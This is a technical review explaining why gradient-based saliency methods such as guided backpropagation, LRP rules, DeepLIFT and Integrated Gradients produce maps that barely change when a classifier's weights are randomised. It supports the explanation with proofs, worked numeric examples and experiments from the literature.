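In a deep network, the signal that reaches the lowest convolutional layer has come back through all the layers above, so it is no longer a single weight V. Nie and colleagues argue that if those layers have random weights, the incoming signals still behave approximately like independent normal draws with mean zero. These signals can therefore replace V in the calculation.

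This explains why guided maps survive the early steps of a cascade. The upper layers affect the average only through the mean of max(V, 0), which is positive and the same for every patch and class. New random weights change which signals are positive, but about half of all signals will be positive either way, and the corresponding filters still add up to the patch.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), Zheng, Sang and Xu find a gap in the extension to deep networks. Once guided backpropagation has discarded negative signals in an upper layer, the signals it sends down resemble the values that the layer below computed on the forward pass. The two are then no longer independent, so the mean of their product no longer equals the product of their means. Zheng and colleagues prove that this resemblance brings the map closer to the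 input when the filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Large random filters nearly meet these conditions.

Their experiment on VGG-16 agrees with the proof. They started from the plain gradient and switched layers to the guided rule one at a time, from the output down. The cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as more layers used the rule, and it was much higher with random weights than with trained ones.

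The rotation argument works for any weight distribution in which all directions are equally likely, not just the normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues compared normally distributed weights with weights drawn from a ring, which also favours no direction, and found about the same similarity to the image. Drawing each weight separately and uniformly between −1 and 1 favours some directions. This gave a significantly lower similarity and distorted the colours, but the image was still recognisable.

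Guided maps do respond to some changes in the upper layers. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights to zero, the maps lost much more of their content than under randomisation. They kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Random replacement affects this method unusually little because it leaves plenty of filters pointing in every direction.

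### What training changes

Trained filters point in only some directions. Those in the lowest layer respond mostly to edges, so a patch of plain sky may get no positive response from any of them. The forward condition then blocks every signal travelling back to that patch. Nie and colleagues call the regions that no filter covers "dead zones". Higher convolutional layers block more patches, so a trained network gives only a partial copy of the image.

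This partial copy resembles the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The two looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained VGG-16 lost the leaves and branches around a bird but kept the bird's outline. The background disappeared in the upper layers and the colours in the lower ones.

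The class has little effect on which patches survive. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between its convolutional layers and the logits. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the lowest of these layers and found that the units' weights had almost the same distribution, a narrow bell curve around zero. They infer that all units in this layer have roughly the same guided map, F.

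The map for a class is a weighted sum of these unit maps, and the backward ReLU makes all the weights zero or positive. Suppose three units with the same map F receive the signals 3, 1 and 2 for "cat", and 1, 4 and 0 for "dog". The cat map is then 6F and the dog map is 5F, which are the same picture after rescaling.

The inference from two histograms is the weak step, because two units can have the same distribution of weights and still attach their large weights to different features. The inference works if the weights are so thoroughly mixed that only their distribution matters, as in a random network, but comparing two units cannot establish this for a trained network. The direct comparisons of maps are better evidence.

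### Tests on trained networks

Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two classes' saliency maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more between classes than guided backpropagation's did.

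The low distances are strong evidence that the guided and DeconvNet maps contain little information about the class. The high distance for the gradient is weaker evidence that its maps do contain such information. Two unrelated patterns of noise are also far apart, so the gradient maps differed greatly even in the random network, which cannot distinguish cats from dogs.

Another test used an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to change the network's answer. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda until the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, though the photograph looked the same to a human viewer. The gradient map changed significantly, while the guided and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. One would expect this from methods that copy the image, but a single photograph cannot show how often it happens.

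They also built partly trained versions of VGG-16. In one series, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all the layers above random. As they included more trained convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once the trained layers included the lowest layer of the top convolutional block, loading trained weights into the rest made almost no difference to the map, even in the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a decision.

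In the other series, they randomised one layer and left the rest trained. Randomising the lowest convolutional layer blurred the map. The map stayed sharp when they randomised a layer in the middle block, but much of the background returned. When they randomised a layer in the top block, the map stayed sharp and the background remained absent. Guided backpropagation is therefore insensitive mainly to the upper layers, and training in the lower layers does affect the map.

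That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that guided maps did not change at all, even at the end of the cascade. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the test and got different guided maps from those that Adebayo and colleagues had published for the junco. They confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomisation reached the lower layers, so the complete absence of change was partly due to a programming error.

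The main criticism still holds after the correction, because Sixt and colleagues still found that guided backpropagation ignored the upper layers of VGG-16, including the output layer. Their remark about the bug concerns the cascade, so it is unclear whether the bug also affected the two X-ray maps. The theory suggests that both X-ray maps should show outlines, but that the map from the random network should show more of the background.

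### Guided Grad-CAM and RectGrad

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarse Grad-CAM map, whose value is nearly constant across a small area. If randomisation lowers this value from 0.9 to 0.3, the outlines in the area fade to a third of their strength but stay on the same pixels. They vanish only where Grad-CAM falls to zero. The product can therefore highlight a different region after randomisation, but it is still a mistake to treat the fine detail within that region as evidence of what the network used, as it is with the guided map alone.

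*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) introduced RectGrad in an attempt to keep guided backpropagation's sharp pictures without its defect. At each ReLU, RectGrad multiplies the backward signal by the unit's output and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Suppose three units have outputs 2, 3 and 1 and receive the signals 4, 1 and 5. The products are 8, 3 and 5. With a threshold of 4, RectGrad passes back 4, 0 and 5, whereas guided backpropagation would pass back all three signals.

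The threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer, and Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th. As a last step, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and removes negative scores. Kim and colleagues prove that with a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative scores removed. Because most ReLU outputs are zero, even percentiles between about 20 and 80 put the threshold close to zero and gave maps that resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the image.

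Kim and colleagues argue that the 2018 theory does not apply to RectGrad with a high threshold, because the product of a unit's output and its signal is not normally distributed and the threshold varies from layer to layer. They also report that RectGrad maps changed substantially on adversarial examples, though their appendix includes cases in which the maps hardly changed. They suggest that those images may have been close to the boundary between two classes, so that altering them barely affected the ReLUs.

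RectGrad did poorly in later randomisation tests. Sixt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 at the recommended 98th percentile, and it failed along with guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, randomised ResNet-50 from the output down and compared maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. RectGrad behaved like guided backpropagation by both signed and absolute rank correlation.

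RectGrad's final multiplication by the image could preserve outlines by itself, but when Zheng and colleagues left it out, the maps from a random VGG-16 still matched the input. Their geometric argument covers RectGrad without assuming that the products are normally distributed. Every filter that RectGrad keeps has responded positively to its patch and enters the sum with a positive weight. A higher threshold keeps fewer filters, but they still point towards the image.

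## Why do some relevance propagation rules ignore the upper layers?

Some relevance propagation rules discard or play down negative contributions. These rules average the relevance again in every layer, so after enough layers they produce nearly the same map wherever the relevance started. Their maps therefore ignore the upper layers. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals, and its maps largely ignore the upper layers too, but for a different reason.

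### Rules for dividing relevance

In relevance propagation (LRP), each unit divides its relevance, meaning its share of the logit, among its inputs. If unit $i$ has output $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ in the layer above with weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$. The basic rule divides unit $j$'s relevance in proportion to these contributions.

Contributions with opposite signs can nearly cancel, which makes the shares very large. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3, the total is only 1, so a unit with a relevance of 20 gives them 60, 20 and −60. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

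$$R_i = \sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right)R_j$$

Here $z^+$ is the positive part of a contribution and $z^-$ is the size of its negative part. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. With α = 2 and β = 1, the maps are sharp and can show evidence against a class, according to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016).

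The z-plus rule is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0, and it ignores negative contributions. Two other methods use it under their own names. Deep Taylor decomposition derives it by approximating each unit's output with a Taylor expansion, and applies it wherever a layer's inputs cannot be negative. Excitation Backprop treats the shares as probabilities, which works because they are non-negative and sum to one. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position.

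The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but strengthens the positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 20 among the three inputs.

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 |
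|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 24 | 8 | −12 |
| Z-plus | 15 | 5 | 0 |

### Why the starting point stops mattering

With the z-plus rule, the shares in a layer form a matrix without negative numbers. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column shows how one unit divides its relevance. The first unit gives 60 per cent to the first input and 40 per cent to the second, while the second unit gives them 30 and 70 per cent. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance at the first unit, written (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it at the second, written (0, 1).

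| Layers passed | Start at "cat" | Start at "dog" | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) | 0.0024 |

Both explanations approach (0.43, 0.57). Each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.3, so after five layers 0.24 per cent of it remains. The logits of the two classes would still give the maps different totals, but rescaling the maps for display removes that difference.

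A matrix with mixed signs can behave quite differently:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1). It rotates both vectors by 45 degrees and stretches them equally, so they remain at right angles after any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. The relevance map is the product of all the layers' matrices, applied to the vector with which the backward pass began. If none of the matrices contains negative numbers, a long product of them approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C=c\,u^\top$. For any starting vector $v$,

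$$Cv=(u\cdot v)\,c$$

The starting vector affects only the number $u\cdot v$, which scales the map. The direction $c$, meaning the pattern of scores relative to one another, is always the same.

The proof has a simple geometric interpretation. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same quadrant (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes the columns in non-negative proportions, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each layer until it is practically a single line.

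The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It also concerns infinitely long products, whereas VGG-16 has sixteen layers of weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the channel numbers of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error.

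That simulation treated each filter as if it covered a single position. In a real convolutional layer, relevance can also spread sideways, but only as far as the filter reaches. The averaging therefore settles the pattern at each position before it evens out differences between distant parts of the image, whereas fully connected layers mix all positions at once.

### Measurements on trained networks

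To measure this collapse directly, Sixt and colleagues kept the weights fixed and replaced the relevance vector at an upper layer with two random vectors. They propagated both down and calculated the cosine similarity between the results at every layer below, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. A value of one means that the starting point no longer matters. In convolutional layers, they compared the vectors at each position separately and took the median.

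They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Besides the LRP rules, they tested Deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image. They also tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use the statistics of a layer's inputs to separate signal from noise.

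All the modified propagation rules except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, though the effect weakened somewhat at high α and β. Z-plus was among the fastest to converge, and even on the six-layer network its median similarity was within 0.000001 of 1. The basic rule amounts to gradient × input on networks of this kind, so its matrices contain both positive and negative entries.

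The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative numbers. Negative numbers are necessary to avoid the collapse, but they are not enough if the positive ones dominate. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* had found in 2017 that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but that z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Rank collapse may explain part of that stability.

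Sixt and colleagues also used the trained network to compare each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to one for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, for example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same image. This is strong evidence because it doesn't involve randomised weights. The trained network computes the two logits with different weights, but the maps barely reflect the difference.

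The other experiment was the usual cascading randomisation, which starts at the output layer and works down. The converging methods kept an SSIM close to one even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. With z-plus and Deep Taylor, randomising the output layer sometimes reversed the sign of the entire map, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original with both the new map and its negative and reported the higher similarity. This is reasonable for testing whether the pattern changed, but with a signed rank correlation the reversed maps would have scored as complete opposites.

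### Why DeepLIFT was the exception

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and negative weights turn one into the other. For example, a relevance of −2 passing through a weight of −3 becomes +6. Because of this mixing, the combined calculation has matrices with both positive and negative entries, so contributions from different paths through the network can cancel.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Positive and negative relevance then had separate chains of matrices, and both chains converged, as the theory had predicted. This experiment is a counterexample to Zheng and colleagues' objection that earlier theories of these maps describe known behaviour without predicting anything new.

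The theory is less complete for the two Pattern methods. PatternNet replaces each weight vector with an estimate of the signal in the unit's input, and these estimates tend to point in the same direction. PatternAttribution multiplies the estimates by the weights. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge. It did converge in their tests, which used a single set of patterns, though more slowly than z-plus.

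### SplitLRP

*Hidden Monotonicity* provides a more extreme case. Its method, SplitLRP, uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to rewrite a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights. It then applies the basic rule, with a tiny constant for stability, to the rewritten network. Because there are no negative weights, the basic rule behaves much like z-plus.

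The table compares maps from before and after *Hidden Monotonicity* randomised the top three layers of VGG-16. The values are averages, and the rank correlations are signed.

| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |

By rank correlation, the SplitLRP maps barely changed when the layers were randomised, and the DeepLIFT maps changed more. SSIM gives the opposite order. A change of scale would explain the SplitLRP results, because it lowers the SSIM but leaves ranks and edge directions unchanged. For instance, if the constants in the SSIM formula are negligible, multiplying every score by 0.41 lowers the SSIM to about 0.5. This is the kind of change expected from rank collapse, in which the upper layers alter the scale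 of the map but not its pattern.

The paper attributes the result to exploding gradients, with the non-negative weights making the backward values so large that changes in the last layers hardly matter. That can't be the whole explanation, since LRP normalises the shares in every layer and the total relevance doesn't grow. The paper's SplitCAM and SplitGrad also use the rewritten network, but they subtract an offset from the backward values, which reintroduces negative numbers. Their rank correlations were much lower than SplitLRP's, between 0.096 and 0.729.

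### When the lower layers are random too

Rank collapse explains why a map can ignore the upper layers, but it does not explain why anything should survive full randomisation. The direction $c$ depends mainly on the matrices nearest the pixels. If we replace the matrix $A$ in every layer of the example with

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.6\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

both explanations approach (0.67, 0.33) instead of (0.43, 0.57). New weights in the lower layers should therefore produce a new map, but the LRP maps in the 2026 comparison still resembled the originals to some extent after the whole cascade.

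A likely reason is the factor $a_i$ in the z-plus rule. The argument that follows is an inference from the formula, not part of Sixt and colleagues' proof. Writing the rule out gives

$$R_i = a_i\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

Suppose the weights are independent draws from the same distribution, and let $m$ be the average of their positive parts. If a unit has many inputs and no few of them dominate, the denominator is close to $m\sum_k a_k$. The numerator, including $a_i$, averages $m\,a_i$. The $m$ cancels, so the average share of input $i$ is approximately

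$$\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

The weights have disappeared from this expression, and what remains is the pattern of activations, meaning the outputs of the units in the layer. Take a unit with 100 inputs, half with an activation of 3 and half with an activation of 1. The activations add up to 200, so a strong input gets an average share of 1.5 per cent and a weak one 0.5 per cent, whatever distribution the weights came from. (This ignores a slight dependence between a unit's weights and its relevance, which favours the strong inputs a little more.)

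The activations still follow the image when the layers below are random. The average output of a random filter followed by a ReLU is proportional to the patch's length as a vector, so the patch (3, 4) produces, on average, ten times the response of (0.3, 0.4). Strong areas of the image tend to give strong activations in the next layer, and the z-plus rule passes more relevance back to them. The rule for the input layer, which is different in many implementations, determines whether the pixel values themselves also enter the map.

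The alpha-beta rule has the same average. Its positive and negative shares both average $a_i/\sum_k a_k$, and since α − β = 1, α times this share minus β times this share equals the share itself. But larger values of α and β increase the random error around the average, which may be why the maps become noisier. In a convolutional layer, the sum in the denominator covers only the area under the filter, so the map shows how strong an activation is relative to its surroundings.

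The trained and random maps should resemble each other only partially, because trained filters respond selectively and one random network differs from the average of many. The rank correlation of 0.299 for the alpha-beta rule on VGG-16 is compatible with this explanation but does not test it.

Binder and colleagues prove a related result about the forward pass through randomised layers. They consider a unit with two equally large groups of inputs, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent. They show that the strong group's advantage also holds for relevance scores under several methods, including a version of LRP. Their theorem concerns a single unit, and they apply it to trained activations below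 randomised layers, so it supports only part of the argument for full randomisation.

### Mixed rules

Many users of LRP apply different rules to different layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, tried a version of the basic rule in the upper layers and z-plus in the rest. *ECQx* (2021), which uses relevance to compress networks, combines LRP-ε in the fully connected layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. According to the paper, gradients become noisier as networks get deeper, and the alpha-beta rule reduces this noise. It sets β to 1 instead of 0 to keep the negative contributions.

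Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones lets information from the fully connected layers through, but it doesn't stop the collapse below them. When Sixt and colleagues tested this mixture on VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the maps, but mostly by making areas brighter or darker. The pattern within each area stayed the same. For example, if the upper layers send a relevance of 9 to one area and 1 to another, and randomisation swaps these numbers, a different area is highlighted, but the pattern inside each area is unchanged.

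The mixed rule helps ResNet-50 less and did not prevent the collapse in that network. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the average-pooling layer below it sends the same vector to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a seven-by-seven grid, where a few small filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Other remedies compare classes. Contrastive LRP scales the map for the chosen class and the map for all the other classes to the same total, then subtracts the second from the first. In the two-unit example, this leaves about (0.0024, −0.0024) after five layers, which looks like a full-strength map after software rescales it. Class information was still a tiny part of each map, but in a deeper network it could shrink below the computer's rounding error. Contrastive Excitation Backprop adds negative numbers to the last layer only, so the layers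 below it converge as before.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, propose a competition between the classes. They make a map for every class and keep a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. With $k$ classes and random weights, the chosen class keeps its score at a given pixel with a probability of about $1/k$, so the map becomes nearly blank. They report that gradient × input and LRP both pass the test with this change.

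A fully collapsed rule, though, would pass in this way without showing anything new about where the evidence for the class is. All the class maps would have the same pattern, scaled by their logits, so the class with the highest logit would win every pixel. Before randomisation, that is usually the class being explained, so it keeps its whole map. Afterwards, it is usually another class, so the map for the original class goes blank.

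### Replies from the developers of LRP

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, accept that LRP maps keep much of their structure after randomisation, but argue that they should. They randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, using five seeds, and left the lower layers trained. They computed the maps with the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, and the basic rule in the fully connected layers. The maps still showed the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and still marked a lake and the grass as irrelevant.

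Binder and colleagues argue that if the trained lower layers do not respond to the lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. This is a good defence of shared blank areas, but it doesn't explain why maps for different classes are nearly identical in an intact network, where one would expect at least some of the relevant features to differ. Their experiment used a mixed rule, so it cannot show that z-plus avoids this problem.

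The choice of rule also matters in tests where researchers know the right answer. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) trained networks on artificial graphs in which only certain nodes carried the signal. When the signal formed a clear structure, LRP-ε and LRP-γ put about 93 to 98 per cent of the relevance on the correct nodes and clearly outperformed alpha-beta and z-plus. When the signal was very sparse, every rule put only about 17 to 23 per cent there. The usual advice for images is different. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends LRP-ε for language but describes alpha-beta and gamma as better suited to convolutional layers.

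Zimmermann and colleagues offer a more limited defence. They treat the alpha-beta calculation as a distribution over routes through the network and measure the distance between two such distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no routes in common. The distribution changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, and by the end of the cascade the distance was about the same as between two random networks. The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights. The maps still kept some of their structure because much of that dependence disappears when the scores for all the routes to a pixel are added up. They conclude that the failure of the maps "stands".

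## Why do input-multiplied maps look the same after their scores have changed?

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT all multiply a number that depends on the weights by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline. Randomising the weights changes the number but not the pixel value or the difference. Black pixels therefore keep scores near zero and bright pixels tend to keep large ones, so the object stays visible even when nearly every score has changed. All four methods retain negative contributions, so the collapse that affects positive-only relevance rules does not explain why these maps look the same.

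### Four methods with a common factor

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) wrote the four methods in the same form in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In the table, $x_i$ is a pixel, $\bar x_i$ is the same pixel in the baseline image, and $S$ is the logit. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the backward signal at an activation function $f$ whose input is $z$, or $\bar z$ for the baseline image.

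| Method | Score of pixel $i$ | Factor at each activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $x_i\,\dfrac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$ | $f'(z)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i-\bar x_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$ | $f'(z)$ at every point on the path |
| LRP-ε | $x_i\,\dfrac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}$ | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\dfrac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}$ | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ |

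The symbol $\partial^g$ stands for a chain rule that replaces the derivative of $f$ with the factor in the last column. The LRP-ε formula assumes that ε is negligible, and the DeepLIFT formula describes its original "Rescale" rule.

LRP-ε divides relevance into shares, but those shares implicitly contain a derivative. Suppose a ReLU unit has inputs 2 and 3 with weights 4 and −1. The inputs contribute 8 and −3, so the unit's output is 5. If the derivative of the logit with respect to this output is 2, the unit's relevance is 5 × 2 = 10. LRP assigns 8/5 of that to the first input and −3/5 to the second, which gives 16 and −6. Multiplying each input by its weight and the derivative gives the same values, 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 and 3 × (−1) × 2 = −6. They match because the output of 5 is both a factor of the relevance and the denominator of each share, so it cancels.

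For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ and the derivative are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-ε therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, every $\bar z$ is zero, so DeepLIFT uses the same factor.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) supplies the remaining step, for Integrated Gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by a positive number multiplies the logit by the same number. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from black to the image, so averaging it, as Integrated Gradients does, changes nothing. All four methods with a zero baseline therefore give the same map in such a network.

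Once a ReLU network has biases, gradient × input, LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT no longer always give the same scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input and LRP-ε both give a score of 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT also gives 1.

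Most classifiers have biases, so their four maps are related but not identical. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as Integrated Gradients applied layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues found that the two agreed closely on most of their networks, but not on one that multiplies unit outputs together.

### Six pixels and two random gradients

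A row of six pixels (two black, one very dark and three bright) shows the effect of multiplying by the input. Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients of two networks with different random weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gradient $u$ | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient $v$ | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
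| $x \times u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.56 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| $x \times v$ | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.72 | −0.54 | 0.84 |

The absolute rank correlation between the two gradients is −0.60. Multiplying both gradients by the image raises it to 0.76, because both maps then have zeros at pixels 1 and 2, a small score at pixel 3 and large scores at the other three. The signed correlation changes little, from −0.37 to −0.41, and three of the four non-zero scores have opposite signs in the two maps.

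These values depend partly on the choice of $u$ and $v$. If we drew many pairs from a normal distribution, the correlation between absolute values would average zero for the gradients and about 0.83 for the products. The correlation between signed values would average zero for both.

The black pixels account for much but not all of the similarity. Among the four other pixels, multiplication raises the absolute correlation from −0.80 to 0.20. If the gradients at all pixels have the same typical size, a pixel of 0.9 typically gets a score nine times as large as a pixel of 0.1, whatever the weights are.

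In a gradient × input map, black pixels score zero if black has the value zero. Many photograph classifiers instead receive pixel values centred on zero. The maps for these networks still take their pattern from the image, but mid-tones stay near zero and very dark pixels can score as highly as very bright ones.

Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment with whole images, multiplying them by random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially when much of the image was zero. They also considered a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. With random weights, its gradient map is white noise, while its Integrated Gradients map is a noisy version of the image.

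Their formula for the linear case contains a slip. They give the Integrated Gradients scores as $(x-\bar x)$ times $w/2$, but the gradient of a linear model is $w$ at every point on the path, so its average is also $w$:

$$(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha=(x_i-\bar x_i)\,w_i$$

With the weights (3, −1), the input (4, 1) and a baseline of zero, the scores add up to the model's output, 11. With the extra factor of 1/2, they would add up to 5.5. This error doesn't affect the argument about appearance, because halving every score leaves the picture unchanged.

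### Is the method at fault, or the display?

The dispute began with a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It reported that trained and untrained networks produced explanations that were similar both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero by definition.

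When the correlations were recomputed for 50 MNIST images, the signed rank correlation fell to zero during the cascade. The absolute correlation over the non-black pixels dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4.

To explain this plateau, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors, as in the six-pixel example. The absolute correlation between the products, again excluding the black pixels, averaged 0.424. The plateau is therefore roughly the correlation one would expect if none of the trained gradient were left.

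The absolute rank correlation for these methods does not fall to zero even when the trained gradient is completely lost. LRP-ε's 0.341 on VGG-16, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random gradients would give on the same photographs.

Sundararajan and Taly also attribute the similarity to the usual practice of plotting absolute values, which hides changes of sign. When they gave positive and negative scores separate colours, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps were disjointed.

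Rescaling each map for display also hides a change in the sum of its scores, which approached zero as more layers became random. For each digit, this sum equals the difference between its logit and the logit of a black image.

The later "Sanity Checks" paper includes signed correlations and signed pictures, and agrees that the signs change. The remaining disagreement is about viewers. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling hides the total, but argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and call for more work on the display. They also say they have shown only that the workshop paper did not prove the methods untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy. Neither side tested what viewers conclude from signed maps.

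Signed colours are probably more useful for digits than for photographs. Ancona and colleagues removed sets of pixels and compared the change in the output with the sum of the pixels' scores. On a trained Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect, and their maps contained a lot of fine-grained noise. If neighbouring pixels alternate between positive and negative both before and after randomisation, a viewer will struggle to notice that the signs have changed.

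### Removing the input factor

Leaving out the multiplication tests this explanation directly. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients with a version that only averages the gradients along the path. They randomised an Inception network in a cascade, with ten random draws at each step.

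Without the input factor, the maps looked random from the third step onward, whereas the maps with it kept the structure of the image and had almost twice the SSIM with the original map. DeepLIFT also lost the structure without its input factor. On an MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, the ordinary Integrated Gradients maps still followed the digit, but those without the input factor barely showed it.

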